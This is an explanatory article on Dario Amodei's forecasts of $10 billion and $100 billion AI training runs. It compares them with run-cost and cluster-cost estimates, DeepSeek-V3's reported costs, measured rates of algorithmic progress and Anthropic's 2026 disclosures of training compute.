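# Dario Amodei's forecasts of $10 billion and $100 billion AI training runs

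## What Amodei forecast in 2024 and what the figures measure

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. In interviews in 2023 and 2024, he forecast that the cost of training a leading AI model would rise roughly tenfold at a time, from about $100 million to $1 billion, then to $10 billion, and perhaps to $100 billion by around 2027. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model cheaply, he argued that falling costs lead companies to spend more on training.

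Amodei's forecasts are easy to misread because he did not always say what the figures measured. A figure like "$100 billion" can mean the cost of producing one model, the price of the machines used to produce it, or everything a company spends on computing, and these amounts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Training runs and scaling laws

A training run is the computation that produces one model. A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage, the program rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic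 operations, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred million billion billion operations. One chip would take far too long to do that many, so companies connect thousands of chips into a cluster and run them together for weeks or months.

Laboratories pay for ever larger runs because of scaling laws, regularities that link the size of a run to the quality of the model. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that he first noticed in late 2014, while working on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, that networks kept getting better with more layers, more data and longer training. In early 2020 he and his colleagues published measurements of the same pattern for language, and later that year for images, video and mathematics. The scaling laws describe the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. The loss follows a power law, so multiplying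 the computing by a fixed factor cuts it by roughly a fixed proportion. A laboratory that wants another such cut has to multiply its spending again, which is why people in the field forecast costs in factors of ten.

The extra computing has to go into both a larger model and more data. *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gives the rule that when computing grows by a factor of n, the model and the data should each grow by the square root of n. A run with 100 times the computing thus trains a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Amodei, speaking to Fridman, compared this to a chemical reaction, which stops if one ingredient runs out.

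Scaling laws predict particular skills much less well than they predict loss. In August 2023 Amodei told another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that researchers could sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures but could not predict when a model would learn arithmetic or programming. So a company that pays ten times as much for its next model knows roughly what loss the model will have but has to guess what it will be able to do. Nobody had a satisfying theory of why scaling works, either; Amodei called it "almost entirely an empirical fact". At the Council on Foreign Relations he recalled that he and his colleagues had measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and had forecast that the trends would continue up to $10 billion. That forecast extrapolated over six or seven factors of ten, of which the $100 million models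 of 2023 had covered four or five.

### Three ways to count the cost

Run cost is the cost of the chip time and power that one training run uses. Cluster cost is the price of buying and housing all the chips, which then run many other jobs over several years. Company compute spending is everything a company pays for computing in a given period, including experiments, final training runs and serving customers.

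If a company pays $1 billion for a cluster that it expects to last four years, a three-month training run on the whole cluster uses one sixteenth of that life, or about $62 million of the purchase price. On a $100 billion cluster, the same run would use about $6 billion. Electricity adds to both figures, but they remain far below the purchase prices. A journalist could therefore accurately report the cost of the second project as $100 billion, for the cluster, or about $6 billion, for the run.

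Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, made this calculation for real models. The team, from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University, did not assume a fixed lifetime. They let the value of the hardware fall as newer chips come out, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after one year. Their formula then comes to this:

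run cost ≈ value of the cluster at the start of the run × length of the run in years × 0.32

Cottier and colleagues add energy separately, and it averages 9 percent of the total. By their method, a three-month run costs about $81 million on a new $1 billion cluster and about $58 million on a year-old one, so the simple four-year rule is roughly right. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million and the run cost $40 million, a ratio of twenty to one.

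Developing a model costs more than its final training run because it also involves experiments, failed attempts and evaluations. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run, and that the hardware cost of developing GPT-4 was $90 million. This measure still covers only one model and excludes the cost of serving it to customers. All three measures exclude salaries, although research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost in the four models for which the team calculated it.

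The cost of a training run depends on how it is calculated. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same chip time at public cloud rental rates, their estimates doubled on average, because a renter also pays the cloud provider's margin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million to train, according to the Fortune article *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024). That is more than two and a half times the $40 million estimate for the same model. Amodei usually gave his figures for current models with a margin of a factor of two or three either way, which is about as precise as such estimates can be.

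### The forecasts from August 2023 to November 2024

Amodei made versions of this forecast well before 2024. When Patel suggested in August 2023 that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost about $100 million, Amodei replied that the order of magnitude was "not wrong". He expected spending on the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something", which would bring it to $10 billion, but he gave no date. The phrase "$10 billion training runs" in the interview is Patel's. Meyer quotes a more definite remark from the same month, in which Amodei expected models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and said that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." In September he gave Midha a similar but more cautious forecast of several billion dollars in 2025, "perhaps even $10B".

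Amodei gave his next forecast in April 2024, in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. The Decoder quotes him as saying that models then in training, due later in 2024 or early in 2025, cost closer to $1 billion, and that costs would get "more towards $5 or $10 billion" in 2025 and 2026.

Amodei added the $100 billion figure to his forecasts in June 2024 on "In Good Company", the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In the episode, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic* (2024), he said a current model cost $100 million and some models in training cost "more like a billion". He thought the cost would go to "10 or a hundred billion" in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". When the host, Nicolai Tangen, asked whether a $10 billion model would come the next year, Amodei answered that training of such a model could start sometime in 2025. The episode's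 machine transcript garbles names, such as "Entropic" for Anthropic, but Sherin Shibu, in *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?* (2024), reported the same figures for current models and those in training.

In the November interview, Fridman asked Amodei whether the cost of ever larger data centers might limit computing power. Amodei guessed that most leading companies were operating at a scale of roughly $1 billion, within a factor of three. He expected that to rise to a few billion in 2025 and thought it might exceed $10 billion in 2026. He said companies probably had ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters" by 2027, and that he thought all of this would happen.

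| Date | Cost at the time | Next steps | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, to Patel | About $100 million | About 100 times more, no date | Spending on a model (run cost) |
| September 2023, to Midha | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | $1 billion in 2024; several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 | Cost of a model (run cost) |
| April 2024, to Klein, in The Decoder | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3; near $1 billion for models in training | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | Cost to train a model (run cost) |
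| June 2024, to Norges Bank Investment Management | $100 million; near $1 billion for some models in training | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027; a $10 billion run could start in 2025 | Cost of a model (run cost) |
| November 2024, to Fridman | About $1 billion, within a factor of 3 | A few billion in 2025; perhaps above $10 billion in 2026; ambitions for $100 billion by 2027 | Models at first, clusters for the $100 billion |

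Amodei's June forecast, the boldest of the five versions, put the $10 billion step in 2025. By November he had moved it to 2026. This delay is smaller than it looks, because a run that starts late in 2025 may well produce its model in 2026, and Amodei had already spread the step over both years when he spoke to Klein.

The change of unit matters more. Amodei used $100 billion in June for what a model might cost and in November for the price of a cluster. Under the four-year rule, a three-month run on a $100 billion cluster costs about $6 billion, so the training cost implied by the top of the forecast fell by a factor of sixteen.

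Amodei probably did not mean to lower his forecast. A literal $100 billion run would need $1.6 trillion of hardware if it lasted three months, and $400 billion if it lasted a full year. Nothing else he said in June points to sums of that size. The largest project in the news that spring was a $100 billion data center that Microsoft was reportedly considering for OpenAI. It seems more likely that he was speaking in round orders of magnitude and did not always measure the same thing.

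By contrast, his starting point of $100 million for the models of 2023 is clearly a run cost. It is within a factor of three of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues found for GPT-4's run, and only an eighth of what they found for its hardware. The November starting point is harder to classify. "Roughly 1 billion" fits both the price of a cluster like GPT-4's and what he had said in April and June about the cost of models in training. The trade publication DCD took the whole answer to be about data centers. That reading fits Fridman's question, but Amodei's next words were "Those are the models that exist now or are being trained now."

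### What the money would buy, and what could get in the way

Amodei tied the June figures to a prediction about what models could do. If spending reached $10 billion or $100 billion, and algorithms and chips kept improving at the same pace, he saw "a good chance" that models would by then be "better than most humans at most things." Better chips let a dollar buy more operations, and better algorithms let a developer get more out of each one. The hundredfold increase in spending he described to Midha came on top of both improvements, and he singled out the H100, Nvidia's new chip, as a particularly big jump.

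Amodei told Fridman that the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software engineering tasks, had risen from 3 or 4 percent to about 50 percent in ten months, and he guessed that it would reach about 90 percent in another year. Extending such trends would put models above the highest human professional level within a few years. He said $100 billion might not be enough, in which case companies would need either more scale or a more efficient way of training.

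He also acknowledged that the extrapolation could fail if developers ran out of data. The internet holds hundreds of trillions of words, but much of the text is repetitive or written to rank well in search engines, and a growing share may come from AI models. He expected to get around this with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which is text that models generate. As a precedent, he cited AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level purely by playing against itself.

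Amodei had a different worry about a plateau with no known cause, because developers could not prepare a remedy for it. Models might stop improving as they grow, and developers might then need a new architecture or optimization method. He told Fridman that he had seen no sign of this, but conceded that he had "nothing but inductive inference" for expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten. He had earlier suggested to Patel how such a failure might happen. Next-word prediction trains a model on every word, but a skill like programming may depend on a few rare ones, and the training signal from those could be lost among the rest. DCD, however, ended its report on the Fridman interview by noting that OpenAI and Google had both found there may be limits to scaling.

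In June, Tangen suggested to Amodei that Anthropic could not afford a $10 billion model. Amodei replied that the company had raised a little over $8 billion to date, which was less than one such run would cost. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Meyer that a company spending 1 percent of GDP on a single run would need "quite good" capabilities in return. Amodei accepted that few could take part in the race, and he expected a lively market for small models alongside it.

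### The forecast from the historical trend

Within weeks of the Klein interview, Cottier and colleagues published a far lower projection than Amodei's. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected 41 that had ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they were released, and estimated the cost of each training run. Between 2016 and the end of 2023, that cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs grew at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion at the start of 2027. At the upper end of the interval, it would cost about $2.3 billion.

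Most of the gap between this projection and Amodei's figures comes from the growth rate. A rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027 is tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in all, whereas the historical trend gives a fourteenfold rise over the same three years. The two forecasts also rest on different evidence. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated the cost trend of past models, while Amodei, who runs one of the few companies that train such models, was describing runs already under way and what he took his competitors to be planning. Cottier and colleagues took his April remark about $1 billion runs to refer to run cost, noted that it put that milestone well ahead of the trend, and granted that their own estimates might be too low in absolute terms.

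Trend projections from the period also differed. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer in April 2024 that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because computation was growing fourfold while efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. Epoch's median projection, which Sevilla called "a naive extrapolation", put the hardware cost of the most expensive models at $140 billion in 2030, about three years after Amodei's date for $100 billion.

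The rest of the gap comes from the difference between the cost of buying a cluster and the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues also tracked the cost of buying the hardware behind each model, and found that it grew 2.5 times a year. At that rate, GPT-4's $800 million hardware cost would grow to about $26 billion at the start of 2027 and about $65 billion at the end. A $100 billion cluster in 2027 would therefore cost between one and a half and four times the trend, which is bold but not outlandish. A $100 billion training run that year would cost about forty to ninety times the trend for training runs.

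## January 2025: the cost-curve argument after DeepSeek

Two months after the Fridman interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to undercut Amodei's forecast. It had released a language model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and said it cost about $6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent. If $6 million could buy a model close to the best American ones, investors had reason to doubt that anyone would pay for a $10 billion run.

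The $6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which counts 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s: 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for the remaining stages, including reinforcement learning. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each word or word fragment, which keeps the chip time down.

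DeepSeek's figure covered only the training run, and the company said it left out earlier research and experiments. Bank of America still called the figure "misleading" for those omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. The figure also leaves out the cost of training the R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3. The reported chip hours look sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of this design, so V3's low cost is consistent with the scaling laws.

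Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025) argued that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion, because cheaper training leads companies to spend more on it.

### Scaling, multipliers and reinforcement learning

Amodei began by illustrating the scaling laws with invented numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He thought a tenfold increase in spending might make the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill.

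New ideas and better chips shift this curve. Amodei called each improvement a compute multiplier. With a 2x multiplier, a company can reach 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. Their effects multiply, so four small ones and one medium one cut costs by a factor of about four.

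If training becomes twice as cost-efficient, a company that had planned to spend $100 million can build the same model for $50 million. It can also spend the full $100 million on a better model, which on Amodei's illustrative curve would solve about 66 percent of the tasks instead of 60. Amodei argued that companies choose the better model, so the savings end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models" and only a company's finances cap what it spends.

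Amodei claimed both that companies reinvest what they save and that their budgets rise. Reinvesting the savings would only keep the budget for a run where it was, and his illustration does not establish the stronger claim that budgets rise. On his curve, a tenfold increase in spending buys 20 points both before and after the shift, so the multiplier alone gives a company no new reason to enlarge its budget. For budgets to rise, each further step in ability has to be worth more to customers than the one before. Amodei believed this, and attributed the rising budgets to the great value of models further along the curve. His argument therefore depends as much on demand for very capable models as on engineering.

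His third dynamic was a change in what companies scale. From 2020 to 2023 they had mostly scaled pretraining. In 2024 they began to scale RL that trains a model to write out a chain of reasoning, and OpenAI released the first prominent result, o1-preview, that September. Spending on this stage was still so low that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Amodei described a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He guessed that R1 had cost very little to make from V3, and he expected companies to raise their RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. If he was right, R1's low cost was weak evidence of what its successors would cost.

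Anthropic's figures later showed how much the RL stage can add. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models, a measure that RL does not affect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

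Amodei considered V3 the real innovation and R1 largely a repeat of OpenAI's work, but not everyone accepted this ranking. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a reader asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a related model that DeepSeek trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples.

### How fast the curve moves

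Amodei's starting point for the rate was 1.68x a year, from a paper his team at OpenAI had published in 2020. The figure matches Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the operations it takes to train an image classifier as accurate as AlexNet, a celebrated network of 2012. By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44, which means that it halved every 16 months:

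2^(12/16) ≈ 1.68 per year

Hernandez and Brown deliberately counted operations and left hardware out, but they noted that dollar costs can fall much faster. In one public competition, the cost of training a standard image model dropped from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year because of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

Amodei thought algorithmic progress had probably sped up since 2020. He guessed that the combined rate of improvement from algorithms, engineering and hardware was now "maybe ~4x/year", but didn't show how he derived that figure.

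### The test of DeepSeek-V3

Amodei then checked whether V3 was cheaper than this rate would predict by comparing it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained nine to twelve months before the essay. At 4x a year, he expected an equally good model to cost 3 to 4 times less by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be weaker by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek. Multiplying the two factors shows that a model like V3 could cost as little as about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend.

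Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, saying only that it was "a few $10M's". A cost of $20 million to $50 million would be about 3 to 8 times DeepSeek's $6 million, which is within the 8x difference he allowed for, or close to it. He concluded that DeepSeek's costs were "on-trend at best and probably not even that."

The result is less certain than Amodei made it sound. By his account, DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December, and the US models it matched were seven to ten months older. Over that gap, a trend of 4x a year reduces costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2, or 4.5 to 6.3 after the allowance for a weaker model. V3 would then be ahead of the trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $25 million to $35 million, depending on the gap. The allowance, a factor of two, is also open to dispute. Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal evaluations, whereas DeepSeek reported results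 comparable to Sonnet's on standard tests, though slightly weaker on engineering tasks. Without the allowance, V3 would be ahead of the trend even if Sonnet had cost only $30 million.

Even so, V3 would be ahead by a factor of about two, while many people had been talking about a factor of hundreds. The popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the billions that US companies spend mixes the cost of one training run with company compute spending. Press reports said DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H800. Amodei could not confirm this, but he put their cost at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million. DeepSeek's spending therefore comes to about $6 million for the run, $41 million for the cluster it used, or $1 billion for all the company's chips.

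### What the argument adds to the forecast

Amodei's 2024 forecasts were about spending alone. A rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in three years is a factor of 4.6 a year. If each dollar also buys four times as much every year, the two rates multiply:

100 × 4³ = 6,400

The 2027 run would have 6,400 times the effective compute of the 2024 run, so a company using 2024 methods and chips would have to spend $6.4 trillion to match it. Roughly half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, would come from efficiency. The calculation holds only if both dollar figures measure the same thing, which is doubtful because Amodei switched between the cost of models and the cost of clusters.

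The forecast is closer to the past trend than the dollar figures suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by about 1.3x a year. At that rate, spending growth of 4.6x a year would increase the number of operations used in training by about 6x a year. That number had been growing about 5x a year for the largest models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

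In the essay, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, most likely in 2026 or 2027. He did not forecast a $100 billion training run. The tens of billions are a price for hardware, since two million chips at $20,000 each cost $40 billion. With that cost spread over four years, a three-month run on the chips would cost about $2.5 billion. He also expected US and Chinese companies to apply DeepSeek's methods to "multi-billion dollar models". This is a forecast of run cost, and it is much lower than his June forecast.

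Amodei made this argument to defend US export controls on AI chips. If savings always go into smarter models, whoever has the most chips still has the smartest model, and the skill of DeepSeek's engineers makes the controls more important. He was sure that several US companies would have millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from having them too. Smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but were unlikely to move a million. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice as "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI". Falling costs also help the side with fewer chips, which complicates the argument. If algorithms improve 3x a year, a country with a tenth of the chips reaches any given level about two years late. Amodei acknowledged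 that the American lead might be temporary, but answered that AI could help build better AI, which might make the lead last.

### Sonnet and the billion-dollar frontier

Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and had campaigned for export controls before R1 appeared, so he had two reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. Outsiders cannot check the facts that best support his argument, which are Sonnet's cost and how far V3 really trailed it. He did accept DeepSeek's cost figure, although he noted that outsiders could not verify how much text the company had used.

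The cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a problem for Amodei's forecasts. Anthropic released it in June 2024, the same month Amodei spoke of $100 million models and of others in training near $1 billion. Sonnet was his company's best model, and it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It outscored GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks, and even the lower estimate for GPT-4's run, $40 million, is in the same range. At least in this case, Anthropic got a better model without clearly spending more, which would be unexpected if savings always went into larger runs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wondered how models costing $10 million to $100 million could justify the revenue that investors expected of Nvidia.

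Amodei's essay answers much of this objection. He called Sonnet "mid-sized", so its cost does not show what the largest runs cost. He also wrote that companies use many more chips than their headline models need, partly for research and partly for larger models that are not yet ready or that took more than one attempt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. A Sonnet run would be roughly 5 to 12 percent of that, which is consistent with his account. But this supports only a claim about total spending. Amodei named no finished model that had cost $1 billion, so the claim about single runs had to be tested against the models of 2025 and 2026.

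### Later estimates of the rate

Researchers have since tried to measure the rate that Amodei guessed. Most of them count the operations needed to reach a fixed level of ability and leave out the price of hardware, so their figures must be multiplied by about 1.3 to be comparable with his. The best-known estimate for language models, which Epoch AI researchers published in 2024, is about 3x a year. Including hardware raises it to 3.9x, almost exactly Amodei's 4x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares his 4x with two such estimates of 3x without adjusting for hardware, so it slightly understates the agreement.

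Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher figure. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, and then related a model's capability C to its training operations F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and finds that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Including hardware improvements, the rate is nearly 8x a year, twice Amodei's guess. But the result depends heavily on k, and across the three families the rate could be from 1x to 50x.

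Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year once RL is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. It says the evidence supports Amodei but calls that evidence "pretty shoddy".

DeepSeek was matching a level of capability that others had already reached, so its case calls for a different measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing that any model has needed to reach a given level, and finds that it fell 16x to 60x a year between 2023 and 2025. At 16x, a model that equaled Sonnet seven to ten months later would need 5 to 10 times less computing, and V3 would be on trend even without adjusting for its being weaker than Sonnet. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one and does not count the larger one's cost, may account for part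 of this fall. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

Controlled experiments give lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12 and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7, a combined gain of about 1.9x a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found a gain of about 1.6x a year with data and model size held fixed, and only minor engineering gains that counting operations would miss. If that is right, engineering cannot explain much of Amodei's increase from 1.68x to 4x.

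| Estimate | What it covers | Rate a year | With hardware at 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.68x | 2.2x |
| Epoch AI researchers, 2024 | Language models, pretraining | 3x | 3.9x |
| Amodei | Leading models, in dollars | 4x | Already included |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading language models | 6x | 8x |
| Epoch AI | Language models, including RL | 10x | 13x |
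| MIRI | Catching up with an earlier model | 16x–60x | 21x–78x |
| Patel and Han | Small models, pretraining | 1.9x | 2.4x |

The 2024 estimate and Ho and colleagues' estimate are the most similar in kind to Amodei's, and they put his 4x at the low end of a plausible range. His three-year figure of 6,400 depends heavily on the rate used, and would be about 1,500 with Patel and Han's rate or 47,000 with Ho and colleagues'. Anthropic may have better numbers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their own progress every few months, and he has urged them to publish the data.

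Multiplying efficiency by spending also assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, starts from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but it can account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Much of the rest appeared only at larger scale, and the paper attributes 72 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Improvements of this kind make the scaling curve steeper instead of just shifting it, so the next tenfold increase in spending buys more than the last one did. That would give companies a reason to increase their budgets, which Amodei's illustration lacks. Some of the 64-fold efficiency gain in his three years would also depend on companies making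 the hundredfold increase in spending.

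## What single training runs cost in 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 Amodei expected the largest models to cost a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. The best evidence of what happened comes from Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Amodei's company, Anthropic. Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that training had taken less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

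Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the same statement on X that day. He later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning (RL), according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Without that clarification, readers could have assumed that the models were cheap to pretrain and that most of the money was spent on RL, where Amodei had expected spending to reach billions.

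Laboratories usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic also has an interest in reporting low figures for Claude, because they make its engineers look good and support its position on regulation. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10^25. That position is not purely self-interested, since McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

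The disclosure also fits what Anthropic said earlier about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its model of February 2025. The company contacted the business professor Ethan Mollick and told him that Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, "though future models will be much bigger." Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Mollick's account.

### From operations to dollars

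The conversion uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a large run might achieve 40 percent of that peak, or 4 × 10^14 a second:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP a second) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $140 million

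$10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. A run at that price, Amodei's figure for 2026, would therefore use at least 70 times as much compute as most of that year's Claude runs.

The rent and the 40 percent of peak are both assumptions. At $3 an hour and 30 percent of peak, the cost doubles to about $280 million. RL may also use chips less fully than pretraining, because the model spends much of that stage writing out answers. If RL made up half of the operations and ran at only 10 percent of peak, the whole run would cost about $350 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a company that owns its chips pays about half the rental price.

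If computing per dollar improves by 1.3x a year, chips three years newer than the H100 would do the same work for a little under half the money, or about $64 million. Using 8-bit numbers can also lower the cost. An H100 works about twice as fast on them as on 16-bit numbers, and Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, works 4.4 times as fast. Anthropic also trains on chips from companies other than Nvidia, so the H100 figures are a common unit for comparing costs, not a description of the hardware it uses.

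As a rough check on the method, a cost of $20 million to $50 million for Sonnet converts to between 1.4 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the model fell short of 10^26. None of these adjustments, alone or together, brings the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run close to $10 billion.

### The largest models

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the most likely exceptions are Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable. The company has not published figures for them. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable using more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 as well. He thought the models below that threshold probably included Opus 4.5 to 4.8.

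Nesov supposed, as an example, that Fable 5.0 had needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $0.4 billion. For Anthropic's next, larger model, he guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or $2 billion. Both figures appear to cover only pretraining. If RL used as much compute as pretraining, the costs would double to about $0.8 billion and $4 billion.

His revisions show how uncertain such estimates are. Before the disclosure, he had estimated that training the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. Afterwards he considered a run with a quarter of the operations but in slower 16-bit arithmetic, which would need about 25,000. Cutting the number of operations to a quarter therefore only halved the estimated cost.

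Before the disclosure, a commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* estimated the size of a training run from the electricity available. The commenter reckoned that each leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in late 2025, including what it used to serve customers. A training run might get 300 megawatts of that, enough for about 200,000 H100s. Over three months at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, those chips would do 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The commenter thought about 10^27 was reasonable for both Mythos and Spud, OpenAI's code name for a model of the same generation. At $2 per chip-hour, the three-month run on 200,000 H100s would cost about $0.9 billion.

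| Model | Training computation | Basis | Cost at $2 per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Below 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic, quoted by Willison | A few tens of millions of dollars (Anthropic's figure) |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26, including RL | Kaplan; McCandlish | Below $0.14 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.0, 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's supposition | $0.4 billion |
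| Mythos and Spud, 2026 | About 1.3 × 10^27, in 8-bit | Commenter's estimate from power supply | $0.9 billion |
| Anthropic's next model, 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess | $2 billion |
| A $10 billion run | 7 × 10^27 | Conversion above | $10 billion |

No sound source supports the claim in some online posts that Mythos cost more than $10 billion to train, and the power estimate makes it very unlikely. Spending $10 billion on chip time in three months would require about 2.3 million H100s drawing 3.4 gigawatts, well above what any one company is thought to have had for all purposes in late 2025. Even a six-month run would have needed 1.7 gigawatts and left little or nothing for customers. People who repeat the figure may be confusing the cost of the run with the cost of the cluster, or with everything Anthropic spent on computing while it developed the model.

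The same arithmetic is evidence against the forecast for 2025. A three-month run costing $3 billion would need about 1 gigawatt, which is between half and all of the capacity a leading company had at the end of that year.

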